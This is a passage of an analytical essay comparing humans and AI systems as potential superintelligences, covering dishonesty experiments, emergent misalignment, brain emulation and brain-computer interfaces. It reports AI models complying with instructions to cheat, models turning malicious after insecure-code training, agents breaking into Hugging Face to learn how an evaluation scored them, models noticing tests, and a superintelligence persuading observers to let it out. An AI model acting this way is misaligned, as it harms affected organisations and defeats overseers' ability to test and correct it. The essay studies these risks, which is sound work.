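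The experiments support the premise that people behave well partly because others can stop them. They can't show how badly most people would behave with real power, because the leaders were dividing small sums among strangers in a short game. Someone might keep a few extra francs and still be horrified by the idea of robbing her neighbours. But the temptation was also small, and it still changed how people behaved.

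### Who refuses to cheat

The closest comparison between people and AI systems is about carrying out dishonest instructions. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports 13 experiments, most of which used a die-roll game. Participants saw ten rolls and reported the results, earning one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

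Köbis and colleagues first studied how people behave when a machine reports for them. Participants instructed the machines, which were simple programs, in different ways. The results were nearly the same in two studies, with 597 and 801 participants.

| Who reported the rolls, and how | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant reported them | 95% |
| A machine followed exact rules that the participant wrote | About 75% |
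| A machine learned from examples that the participant chose | About 50% |
| A machine followed a dial that the participant set between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

People were most dishonest when they could get the machine to cheat without telling it exactly what to do. Somebody who turns a dial towards "profit" can avoid thinking of herself as a liar. This suggests that people will use capable AI systems to do things they would be ashamed to do themselves.

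In the comparison between agents, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, which went to 975 other people and to AI systems. Both kinds of agent nearly always obeyed requests to be honest. When told to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. About half of the human agents refused, although they were paid more for following instructions.

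Köbis and colleagues repeated the comparison with a task closer to real life. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. This time 869 people acted as agents. The AI systems were more reluctant to cheat than in the dice task, perhaps because tax evasion is a more familiar wrong than misreporting dice. Across the two tasks, people carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, while AI systems carried out about 60% in the tax task and about 95% in the dice task.

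The AI systems behaved worse than people because they lacked people's willingness to refuse dishonest requests. Greed doesn't explain the difference, since the systems had nothing to gain from cheating and were just as ready as people to be honest when asked. This may mildly reassure people who worry about an AI with ambitions of its own, but it should alarm those who worry about a dictator with AI soldiers, since past dictators needed the help of humans who might refuse.

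An assistant can be patient and kind in conversation and still fill in a false tax return when told to, so this finding doesn't refute Davidson's claim that current AI systems are nicer than people, but it does show that the claim depends on what researchers measure. The four models also date from 2023 and 2024, and companies have changed how they train models a great deal since then. Newer models might refuse more often or comply even more readily.

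Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings. A general reminder that dishonesty is unfair had little effect on three of the four models. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting the die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions. GPT-4, the oldest model, became mostly honest after any of the warnings, while the newer models were harder to influence. The researchers suggest this may be because the newer models' developers had put more weight on pleasing users. A conscientious person doesn't need a specific ban on each kind of lie, and nobody could write one for every situation a superintelligence might face.

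In another study, participants chose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, but were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. The worry about selection in the previous section was that customers might not notice when an AI system deceived them, but these participants could see the dishonesty and chose it because it paid.

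### Bad code and bad character

Marks and colleagues discussed models that became malicious in general after learning to write insecure code, an effect that Jan Betley and colleagues described in 2025 and called emergent misalignment. Betley's team trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered a request for code with insecure code and didn't mention the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a small set of questions they had selected, they judged about 20% of its answers misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The retrained model's rate of misaligned answers was much lower on a wider set of questions.

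A similar change in a person would be very surprising. If a company paid a programmer to put hidden flaws in its customers' software for a month, she might become cynical about her job or find it easier to lie to customers. Nobody would expect her to start recommending the enslavement of humanity. Her character depends on decades of experience and on relationships with people who would notice if she changed, and a month of this work would not change most of that. She could also tell herself that she was doing it for the money, and keep the job separate from the rest of her life.

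People sometimes change as much as this, but usually for different reasons. Damage to the front of the brain can make a considerate person callous, and armies and gangs have turned ordinary recruits into killers. The recruits normally go through months of pressure among comrades who reward cruelty, and many are still kind to their own families. Human cruelty is often confined to particular victims in this way, but in the experiments on emergent misalignment, the malice spread to topics the training hadn't covered.

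The result is less strange if Marks and colleagues are right that this kind of training changes which character the model portrays. The model would then be switching to a character who better fits the behaviour it was trained on, which a real programmer can't do.

This makes an AI's motives easier to change than a human's, which is dangerous if its makers are careless or its owner is malicious, but can also be an advantage. Wang and others found the pattern of activity behind this kind of misbehaviour in GPT-4o, and reported that training a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore its behaviour. Therapy could not reform a murderer so easily. But retraining only works if someone notices the problem and can still retrain the system, and both conditions might fail with a superintelligence.

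### Agents that went beyond their instructions

In 2026, AI agents acted outside their authorised scope in several cases that affected real organisations. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in the break-in at Hugging Face. In July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had breached three organisations during evaluations that the company had set up wrongly. These cases show what capable agents do when the limits on them fail, though they were not experiments on motive.

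METR's investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers. The investigators did not describe hatred of humans or a plan to rule them, but the agents' motive did not make the attack any less harmful to Hugging Face.

Investigators can read an AI agent's messages and written reasoning, while they have no direct access to a human suspect's thoughts. But the written reasoning may leave out some of what influenced the model, so conclusions about its motives are still uncertain.

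None of these cases had a human comparison group. Companies also hire people to test computer security, with written limits on what they may attack, and some of those people presumably exceed the limits. To find out whether people or AI agents do this more often, researchers would have to give human testers the same task, time and opportunity to stray. They would also have to decide how to handle punishment, since a human tester who breaks into another company could lose her job and go to prison, and an AI agent faces neither risk. If people strayed less often, the reason might be fear of punishment rather than better character.

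### How far the results extend

No subject in any of these studies was superintelligent. The participants in the cooperation experiments were mostly students, and even the most intelligent of them were much closer in intelligence to the others than a superintelligence would be. A trend within the human range can easily stop or reverse outside it. The AI systems in the experiment by Köbis and colleagues were weaker than today's, which are not superintelligent either.

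Sample sizes also mean different things for people and AI systems. Researchers who test 975 people as agents observe 975 separately formed characters, but if they run one model 975 times, they observe the same character repeatedly. If the results of n runs have a pairwise correlation of r, they are equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent observations, so 1,000 runs with a correlation of only 0.1 are equivalent to about 10. Köbis and colleagues had a sample of four models for studying how AI systems in general respond to dishonest instructions, and those four had learned from much of the same text.

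The 700 agents at Hugging Face should likewise not count as 700 separate decisions to break the rules. They were exchanging messages, and agents that run on the same model would probably react to the same message in similar ways, so a single flaw could explain what all 700 did. If 700 out of 1,200 human employees had joined a burglary, we would conclude instead that the company had hired hundreds of criminals.

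Repeated tests of one model still help predict what it will do in similar situations. None of these tests resembles the most important situation, in which nobody could correct the mind being tested. People tend to behave better when they know someone is watching, and AI systems may do the same. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested. Bendahan and colleagues came closest to testing unchecked power by giving leaders complete control over the payouts, but those leaders knew that the experimenters were recording every decision.

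## What digital minds can do that brains cannot

A superintelligent human and a superintelligent AI with exactly the same motives would still differ in what they could do, because only the AI would run on a computer.

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) uses "digital mind" to mean any mind that runs on a computer, whether engineers designed it or copied it from a human brain. It sorts the possible advantages of digital minds over human brains into four groups.

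| Group | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Faster thinking, more memory, more trains of thought at once |
| Self-improvement | Better algorithms, new mental abilities, control over one's own motivation |
| Cooperation | Copying, freedom from conflicts of interest, clearer communication, shared skills |
| Human handicaps | Biases and limits that people have and a digital mind might lack |

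### Better hardware and easier changes

The owner of a digital mind can move it to better computers, which isn't possible with a human mind. Thinking just 10% faster than its rivals would give it more than an extra month of thinking every year. Extra processors don't always make a mind faster, because some steps have to wait for others, but they might let it consider more things at once. Extra storage would let it keep exact records of everything it had read, while people forget most of a book within months.

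A digital mind would also benefit as computers became more plentiful. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 18 million H100s, a common AI processor, at the end of 2025, and projects 40 million at the end of 2026. Many of the memo's rough estimates were made with help from the AI system Claude. Sotala worried that hardware might pile up before anyone could write the software for a digital mind. The first such mind could then start with far more computing power than it needed.

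Better software can matter more than better hardware. Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark on which performance improved about 43 million-fold between 1988 and 2003. Faster computers accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining 43,000. A digital mind that found a better algorithm for something it already did could simply swap it in.

It might also give itself new abilities. People see a blue cup as blue in both yellow and red light, without working it out. A mind with a similar sense for computer code could see at a glance that two very different programs did the same thing. Someone could also deal with an emulated person's fatigue by saving a copy of her while she was rested and going back to it whenever she got tired. But a mind that could edit its own motivation might fool itself. For example, an emulated person might remove her grief by giving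 herself the delusion that her dead friends were alive, and then not want anyone to correct it. Sotala calls this mistake wireheading. Even a mind that avoided it might suffer value drift if an edit changed its goals.

Digital minds could share skills much more easily than people can. When developers train an AI model to write better code, every copy of the new version has that skill immediately. People have to teach one another through speech and writing, partly because brains send out information slowly. According to the figures Sotala used, raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, and the child might still have to learn a trade.

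Sotala's last group of advantages looks weaker now than in 2012. He thought an AI might never have human biases, such as answering an easier question than the one asked. But today's language models learn from human writing and could easily pick up some of our biases. He also warned that many of the advantages depend on how easy a mind is to understand and modify. Today's AI systems are easy to copy but hard to understand, so they benefit more from copying than from deliberate redesign.

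### A thousand copies

If somebody made 1,000 copies of a mind and ran each at ten times human speed, they would do 10,000 person-years of round-the-clock thinking in one year. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, so copies that never rested would do as much work as about 43,800 employees.

Ten thousand people who never rested would also do 10,000 person-years of thinking in a year, but the copies would finish many projects sooner. Imagine a project that would take one person 100 years. Ten of those years consist of steps that each depend on the one before, while any number of workers can share the other 90. The two groups would take:

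- 10,000 people: 10 + 90/10,000, or about 10 years
- 1,000 copies at ten times human speed: (10 + 90/1,000)/10, or about 1 year

This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which n workers who can share a fraction f of a job finish it 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times as fast as one worker. Faster thinking shortens the whole job, including the part that adding workers can't shorten.

Faster thinking doesn't make cells grow or concrete set faster, though. If two of the ten years of dependent steps were spent waiting for cell cultures, the copies would need about 2.8 years instead of one. A fast digital mind would therefore gain most in work like mathematics, programming and persuasion by text, and less in biology.

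### Minds that agree with each other

If an enhanced human were only somewhat smarter than her colleagues, they could follow most of her reasoning, object to it and, if necessary, lock her out of the laboratory. A much smarter human might fool them, but she would still need help from people who could refuse.

Copies of a single mind might not provide this protection. If a plot needs 20 people and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the plot instead needs 20 copies of a mind with the same 5% chance of reporting it, and the copies all decide alike, the chance that nobody does is 95%. With 1,000 plotters, that chance would be almost zero for the humans but still 95% for the copies.

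Large groups of people also struggle to cooperate when nobody is plotting. Sotala cites the economist Mancur Olson's explanation that each member is tempted to leave the work to the others, because one person's contribution hardly affects the result. Copies of a digital mind that cared only about a common goal would not be tempted to do this. Some might accept deletion as long as other copies survived.

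But copies with the same character may still want different things. Each copy of a selfish person would want pleasure and status for itself, so the copies might quarrel. Copies of someone devoted to a cause would get on much better, whether the cause was curing malaria or conquering a neighbouring country. Copies would also become less alike as they had different experiences. And similar agents don't always act together. About 500 of the 1,200 OpenAI agents did not join the attack on Hugging Face, although some of them may have been busy with something else.

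A population of copies could also gain power legally. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses mass-produced minds that might have stronger claims to resources and influence than any human has. For example, if every copy of a citizen could vote, a rich candidate could win an election by buying enough computers to run copies of himself. Denying all copies the vote would prevent this, but would be hard to justify if they were as conscious as we are.

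### Copies are easier to test

Copying also makes a digital mind easier to check before anyone gives it power. Testers could start each test with a fresh copy that has no memory of the earlier ones. If the copies behaved well in all 3,000 independent tests, the testers could be about 95% confident that the mind would misbehave in fewer than 1 in 1,000 similar situations. Nobody could put a candidate for president through 3,000 realistic crises, and even if they could, she would remember the earlier ones and start to guess what the examiners wanted.

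That rate might still be too high for a mind with many copies. Copying makes rare faults easier to find, but it also creates many more opportunities for them to cause harm. If 1,000 copies each made 100 such decisions a day, a failure rate just under 1 in 1,000 would allow almost 100 failures a day.

The tests would also reveal little about situations unlike them. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, suggested first creating advanced AI systems in virtual worlds, where people could watch them before giving them access to our world. But he thought no such virtual world could be both useful and completely sealed. People would have to observe it to learn anything, and a superintelligence that knew about its observers could probably persuade them to let it out, perhaps by describing the diseases it could cure.

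Even imperfect tests would give an AI an advantage over a superintelligent human, because researchers could put the AI through the same temptation a thousand times. A human might pass an interview and a background check, but nobody could test her that way.

### Copying a human brain

Whole brain emulation would copy a particular brain into software in enough detail that the copy thought as the original did. A working emulation would combine a human's motives with a computer's abilities. Emulations should therefore be fairly reassuring to people who fear AI mainly because its motives might be alien, but not to people who fear it mainly because nobody could match its abilities.

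The basic idea of whole brain emulation is to scan a particular brain in detail and build a software model of it, as the researcher Anders Sandberg describes in *Can software suffer?* (2014). *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* divides the work into two problems: finding out how the person's neurons connect, and finding out how neurons behave and change as she learns.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and, according to the memo, 170 trillion connections between them. At roughly 100 bits per connection, a description of the wiring would take up about 2 petabytes, or 2,000 one-terabyte hard drives. Current scanning methods destroy the brain by cutting it up. An electron microscope can show the connections in slices 30 nanometres thick, but scanning a whole brain this way would cost around $100 billion by the memo's estimate. A newer method swells brain tissue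 to 16 to 24 times its normal size so that cheaper microscopes can show the details. It might reduce the cost to around $4 billion.

Learning is harder to emulate, because scientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to signals over milliseconds, but not how its connections change over hours and days. An emulation with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't learn or form new memories. If its makers got the rules of learning slightly wrong, it might be recognisable but have a different personality, like someone who had been taking a drug for years.

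A researcher quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute says scientists don't agree on how accurate a brain emulation would have to be. This matters for safety because a copy could be accurate enough to do useful work but not accurate enough to keep the person's conscience.

### How close emulation is

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide are actively pursuing brain emulation. According to a summary of the paper, the main obstacle is a shortage of experimental data, rather than computers or algorithms. Developers can record every number inside an AI model, even if they can't interpret most of them. But nobody has yet recorded the activity of a whole brain at the level of single cells, even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons.

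The best simulation of that worm reproduces some of its movements but cannot learn. Scientists completed a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024, but they don't have one for a mouse. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, and paying people to correct the resulting map another $7 billion to $21 billion. AI is quickly reducing the need for human correction.

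*State of Brain Emulation 2025* suggests that emulations of insects and small fish could arrive within a decade, for at most a few hundred million dollars per project. If those succeed, Schons's optimistic guess is that a convincing mouse emulation will follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the human date could easily be 20 to 50 years too early. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also expects human emulation to take a few decades.

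AI will therefore probably reach human level well before emulation does, and could then speed up the work on emulation, though not every step. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that even if AI reached human level tomorrow, the first human emulation would probably take at least another year. Researchers would have to grow neurons for one to three months before each round of experiments, test their methods on mice, and prepare the human brain for scanning.

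### What an emulation would cost to run

The first emulations would also be expensive. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that each would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, mainly to hold the state of its connections in memory, and could run at up to about five times human speed. Each running instance of a current AI model needs only 8 to 16 H100s. The table uses the memo's central estimate of 20,000 chips per emulation and its price of $2 per chip per hour, and assumes that an AI instance works ten times as fast as a person.

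| Who does the thinking | Cost of running for an hour | Cost of one person-hour of thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Senior professional | $200 | $200 |
| AI instance | $16 to $32 | $1.60 to $3.20 |
| Brain emulation | $40,000 | $8,000 to $40,000 |

The comparison is rough, because current AI systems still can't do everything a senior professional can. But the cost difference is so large that the example of 1,000 copies is realistic only for AI. At these prices, 1,000 AI instances would cost $140 million to $280 million a year, which a large company could afford. A thousand emulations would cost about $350 billion a year and use half the AI chips in the memo's forecast for the end of 2026. Even then, they could not run at ten times human speed.

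The computing power a digital mind needs also limits how far it could spread by hacking. In 2012, Sotala calculated that a digital mind could run about 12,000 copies of itself if it hacked as many personal computers as the best malware of the time. He assumed that computers would become 100 times more powerful and that each mind would need 10¹³ operations per second. The memo's estimate for an emulation is at least 30,000 times higher, so the same hacked computers couldn't run even one.

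Emulations might need much less computing power if researchers found simpler models of neurons or trained a smaller system to imitate the emulation. But according to the memo, such an imitation probably wouldn't stay faithful to the person over months or years, and anyone relying on her character would need it to.

### Would emulations be safer?

Chalmers thought emulations might be less risky than other AI because he was mainly worried about motives. But he warned that any new differences between emulations' values and ordinary people's would grow if designers made many copies of one person or adjusted a copy's values.

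The forum post *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* also treats alien motives as the greater danger. It accepts that an emulated human would be extremely powerful and cut off from humanity, but considers the risk probably well worth taking, because such a person would be mostly aligned and might be able to protect everyone from unaligned AI.

The post objects to the research that would precede copying a whole brain. Researchers would first learn to copy parts of a brain, and AI companies could use those parts to build more capable systems that lacked the rest of a human's character. If researchers used machine learning to fill the gaps in a brain model, the result might act like a person for 30 seconds and then become steadily stranger. The post therefore argues that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would be worse than solving none of it.

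In the discussion of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, one commenter agreed that most such research is net harmful but defended mapping the brain's connections. He thinks a few thousand small groups of neurons control our innate drives, including some that make people kind, and that scientists work out the function of about ten groups a year. At that rate they would need centuries to finish, but such a map could show them which groups to study first. He hopes their findings would help people build a kind AI. He values the human brain mainly as a source of good motives, which people could learn from without running a copy of it.

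In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon said that emulations would have our values, but that a world with emulations would soon change. Emulated researchers could invent other kinds of AI faster than we can, and a group of copies of one person might take over through trade or hacking. She still leaned towards thinking that emulations would improve our chances, partly because they could give a careful project more time. If the leading project were four years ahead of its rivals and its emulations ran at 1,000 times human speed, they would have 4,000 years to think about safety. At five times human speed, the most the 2026 memo expects at first, they would have 20 years.

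She also pointed out that whoever ran an emulation could test it repeatedly, restart it from a saved copy and keep its goals from changing. This control could help a careful team make emulations safer, but it could also let a dictator keep his workers loyal. If emulations were conscious, they would also need protection from the people who ran them. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, argues that ethicists have paid less attention to this problem than to other problems.

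In his 2014 book, Bostrom raised two further problems with trying to build emulations first. The research might produce AI that borrowed some of the brain's methods without copying anyone's values, which he thought could be especially dangerous. And if emulations did come first, people would still face other AI later. For example, if going straight to AI carried a 20% risk of disaster, while emulations carried a 10% risk but reduced the later risk from AI to 15%, the total risk with emulations would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.85 = 23.5%. To break even, emulations would have to reduce the risk from AI to about 11%.

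The risk from the first step comes mostly from what emulations could do, since they would start with human motives. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concentrate on this kind of risk in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* They conclude that emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, while computers are slower, because its effects would be more gradual. They also think it would be comparatively safe if people could protect their computing time from thieves, but more likely to upset the balance of power between countries if that time were easy to steal. If the memo is right about running costs, the first emulations would be slow and scarce enough for their effects to be gradual, at least until computers became much cheaper.

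*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* gives reasons to doubt that an emulated human would be more trustworthy than an AI. The emulation process might produce someone who was "effectively drunk or insane", and even a perfect copy would face circumstances that no human has ever experienced. Making the emulated person superintelligent would change her brain far more than any drug does, and people might find the effects harder to interpret than changes to an AI they had designed. The author also expects emulations to be too slow and expensive to compete with AI.

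Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) assumes that brain emulation works and becomes cheap. In the world he describes, most workers are emulations of fewer than a thousand unusually productive people, and they typically run at about 1,000 times human speed. Competition between copies drives their wages down to roughly the cost of running them, and the economy doubles every month or so. Ordinary humans can no longer compete for jobs and live on their investments, if they have any.

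Hanson does not think this world would be a disaster. He argued that it matters more for AI systems to obey the law than to share our values, and law-abiding emulations would presumably respect the property of retired humans. Chalmers replied that a system much more powerful than us, with sufficiently different values, would have little reason to obey our laws. He added that its own laws might protect us no better than ours protect ants. This objection applies less to emulations, which would at least begin with human values. But retired humans would still depend on the goodwill of minds that outnumbered them, thought 1,000 times faster and no longer needed their work.

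## Whether brain-computer interfaces could let humans keep up

Engineers could connect a person's brain to a computer instead of copying it into one. A brain-computer interface, a device that reads from or writes to the brain, would leave her own brain in place, so she might gain some of a machine's abilities and keep her human motives. Some of the people building advanced AI have said that humans should aim for this.

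### The case for merging

Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, said in 2018 that its long-term purpose was to let people be "symbiotic with AI". He thought people had "a bandwidth problem", because communicating through their fingers was too slow. In 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that an AI exchanging trillions of bits per second would find talking to a human like talking to a tree. His argument has three steps:

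1. Humans fall behind AI because information leaves the brain slowly.
2. Implants can widen the channel.
3. A person joined to an AI would share in its power.

He concludes that merging people with AI would reduce the risk that AI leaves them behind. Erler and Müller (2025) note in *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement* that the ambition to merge is much clearer than the details of how people would do it.

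Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, gave a different reason in *The Merge*, a blog post from 2017. He expected conflict between any two species that both wanted to dominate the planet, and thought humans and AI would be safer as a single team whose members cared about one another. His argument is mostly about motive rather than capability, the main subject of Musk's. Altman also used "merge" more loosely. He thought the merge had already begun, since phones and social media feeds influence what people do and feel. He thought it might take the form of electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot.

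Altman later helped found Merge Labs, a company that hopes to connect brains and AI using molecules and ultrasound instead of implanting electrodes in brain tissue. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it was investing in the company. A few weeks earlier, Musk had written that Neuralink would start high-volume production in 2026 and almost entirely automate the surgery.

### Ten bits per second

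A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. In Twenty Questions, each well-chosen yes-or-no question provides one bit, so 20 questions can pick out one thing from about a million (2²⁰). *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people think and act at about 10 bits per second across a wide range of tasks.

Typing is their simplest example. A fast typist manages 120 words per minute, or two per second. English words average about five characters, and each character carries only about one bit, because readers can usually guess what comes next. After "the next let", for example, "ter" adds almost nothing. The typist's rate is therefore:

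2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Her fingers don't seem to be what holds her back. People can comfortably give a spoken presentation at 160 words per minute, which is still only about 13 bits per second. Zheng and Meister also looked at a contest in which people study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one champion studied it for about 5.5 seconds, so he took in about 12 bits per second (65/5.5). He hardly had to move while studying it. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards took in about 18 bits per second.

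These numbers are tiny compared with what the senses deliver. Zheng and Meister estimate that the light-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. Even an old dial-up internet connection could carry up to about 50,000 bits per second, according to The Transmitter. People process sights and sounds in parallel, but they seem to think about one thing at a time. At a party, they can follow any one of several conversations but not all of them at once, and chess grandmasters consider moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that nobody knows why people can't have 1,000 thoughts at once.

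If the estimate is right, Musk is correct that information leaves the brain slowly but wrong about the reason. A person can't send thoughts faster than she forms them, however good the connection. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead.

A perfect interface would still help some people. A study in Finland described by The New York Times (2024) found that volunteers typed 51 words per minute on average, or about 4 bits per second by the same calculation. If someone who types at that speed could think of what to say at 10 bits per second, a perfect interface would more than double her output speed, though dictation would help about as much.

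Even this gain would apply only to the time she now spends typing. If a report takes her four hours, including 48 minutes of typing, an interface that made the typing instantaneous would save a fifth of her time.

### Is the estimate right?

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objects that Zheng and Meister left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He told The New York Times that including these would give a vastly higher rate. He and a colleague, Pruszynski, made the same objection in a published comment, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026), a review of research on language and perception. But Sauerbrei called Zheng and Meister's argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight", and those tasks matter most for directing an AI.

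Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, roughly estimates how much information the body can express. Describing 14 major joints, with ten possible positions each and ten updates per second, would take about 465 bits per second (14 × log₂10 × 10). By this estimate, the body could carry more information than people consciously put into it. Angle works at Paradromics, which makes brain implants, so he has an interest in showing that they are useful. Yet he accepts that low rates of thought undermine the idea that people's bodies hold them back.

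Other researchers get higher numbers for language. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* cites estimates of 39 bits per second for speech across 17 languages and 28 to 45 for reading. Much of the difference comes from how much context the calculation uses. The speech estimate accounts for how well each syllable predicts the next, while the figure of one bit per character accounts for everything the reader knows about the sentence so far. But even if people think at 40 bits per second, that is very slow for a computer.

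A more serious objection is that all these measurements depend on what people eventually do. Even the champion who studied the cube had to solve it to show what he had learned. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, says that people could therefore have a faster inner stream of plans or ideas that an implant might tap, and that only experiments can show how fast it is.

Jiang gives some reasons to doubt that it is much faster. Mammal brains grew several thousandfold as they evolved, but their main rhythms hardly changed. This may be because muscles work at similar speeds in all mammals, and brains have to keep time with the muscles they control. Human thought may therefore be suited to the pace of a human body. The argument is suggestive at best, since brains that evolved to work at one speed might still be able to work faster. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American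 that neural engineering might never get around the limit.

The rate is also a poor measure of intelligence. Einstein probably didn't write many more words per minute than other physicists, and his most famous equation takes only a few characters. He was exceptional because of his ideas, and communicating them faster would not have improved them. If humans fall behind AI because AI has better ideas, a faster connection does not solve the problem. It also wouldn't give humans one of a digital mind's main advantages, the ability to copy itself.

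### What implants can do

Neurons send one another brief electrical pulses, and an electrode close enough to a neuron can detect them. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads thinner than a hair, which a surgical robot inserts into the part of the brain that controls movement. As the user tries to move her hand, or imagines moving it, a program called a decoder learns which patterns of activity go with which movements. In a simple decoder, each neuron adds to the cursor's movement in a particular direction, and adds more when it is more active.

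Speech decoders work similarly. Electrodes record activity in areas that control the lips, tongue and throat while a person tries to speak. Many times per second, the decoder estimates which sound she is trying to make, and a language model turns these estimates into likely words.

Brain-computer interfaces need to record far more information than they send out. Angle compares them with a speed camera, which needs a detailed image to read a number plate of only a few characters. More electrodes can therefore make an implant more accurate without making its user think any faster.

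The table compares some of the best implant results with ordinary communication, using Zheng and Meister's assumptions of five characters per word and one bit per character.

| Method | Speed | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Implant that decodes imagined handwriting (2021) | 90 characters per minute | 1.5 |
| Implant that decodes attempted speech (2023) | 62 words per minute | 5.2 |
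| Another implant that decodes attempted speech (2023) | 78 words per minute | 6.5 |
| Average typist | 51 words per minute | 4.3 |
| Fast typist | 120 words per minute | 10 |
| Comfortable presentation | 160 words per minute | 13.3 |

The two speech implants from 2023 got about a quarter of the words wrong, so they produced correct words more slowly than their reported rates. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported a much more accurate implant. A man with motor neurone disease used it to speak at about 32 words per minute, with 97.5% of the words correct.

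Cursor control has also improved. Neuralink says that Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive its implant, reached 8 bits per second in 2024 on the company's own test, while its engineers reached about 10 with a mouse. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* found that an interface that needs no surgery reached 0.32 to 0.47 bits per second, while a mouse reached 4.78 to 6.37. The two tests measure speed differently, so each interface can be compared with the mouse in its own test, but the two interfaces can't be compared exactly with each other.

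These results are extraordinary for someone who can't move or speak, but a healthy person can already do the same things faster or more accurately with her voice and a mouse.

Few people have implants of this kind. Patrick-Krueger and colleagues counted 67 participants up to 2023 in a review of clinical trials, and Neuralink reported 21 people in its own trials by January 2026. Nearly all of them have severe paralysis or have lost the ability to speak, because surgery can cause bleeding, infection or brain damage, and few ethics boards would accept those risks for a healthy volunteer.

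No published trial has shown that an implant improves a healthy person's reasoning. Some of the closest results come from people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains, and those results concern memory rather than reasoning. Healthy people can buy headbands that measure brain activity through the scalp. Erler and Müller describe one that was tried in some Chinese schools. Its maker said its data could help students train their attention, but others have questioned such claims and whether the headbands measure attention reliably.

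Writing knowledge into the brain would be much harder than reading a movement from it. Jiang argues that nobody could upload the ability to play the piano by copying a pianist's brain activity, because the skill depends on the pianist's hands, muscles and years of correcting mistakes. Stimulating the brain might still help people learn faster. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write in facts or abstract ideas, which would matter more than physical skills to someone trying to understand an AI's plans.

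### Which part of the pair decides

Suppose an implant did give someone instant access to a superintelligent AI, so that when she thought of a question, the AI's answer appeared in her mind. Would she be superintelligent herself, or would she just have a convenient adviser?

Erler and Müller discuss the difference between a tool and a true enhancement. A calculator does multiplication for someone without making her any better at maths. By the same reasoning, an implant that passes questions to an AI would not improve her own thinking. Some philosophers reply that a tool can become part of a person's mind if she relies on it closely enough. But even if the AI counts as part of her mind, it might be the part that makes the decisions.

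Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, turns this worry into a simple model. It assumes that any thinking that determines whether a person truly consents must happen in her own brain. Let Φ be the brain's capacity and F the flow of information between the brain and the machine. Together, the brain and machine can do an amount g(Φ, F) of consent-related thinking, where g increases with both Φ and F. The brain has to handle everything that passes through the connection, so F can't be greater than Φ. The amount of consent-related thinking can therefore never exceed g(Φ, Φ), however powerful the machine becomes.

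The result follows almost directly from the assumption, so it will not persuade anyone who thinks a machine could do some of a person's consenting for her. But it describes a real problem, which is that the person can check a smaller share of the thinking as the machine does more of it. If 1,000 copies of an AI each produced 50 words of reasoning per second, they would produce 3 million words per minute. The average adult reads about 238 words per minute, so she could read about one word in every 12,600. An implant that doubled her reading speed would let her read about one in 6,300.

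She could still set the goals and leave the details to the AI, as people do with lawyers and surgeons. This is the most plausible way for her to share in its power, but it only works if the AI does what she wants. She could instruct an aligned AI with a keyboard, and a faster connection wouldn't make a misaligned one follow her instructions. Merging therefore seems to require much of the alignment that it is supposed to provide.

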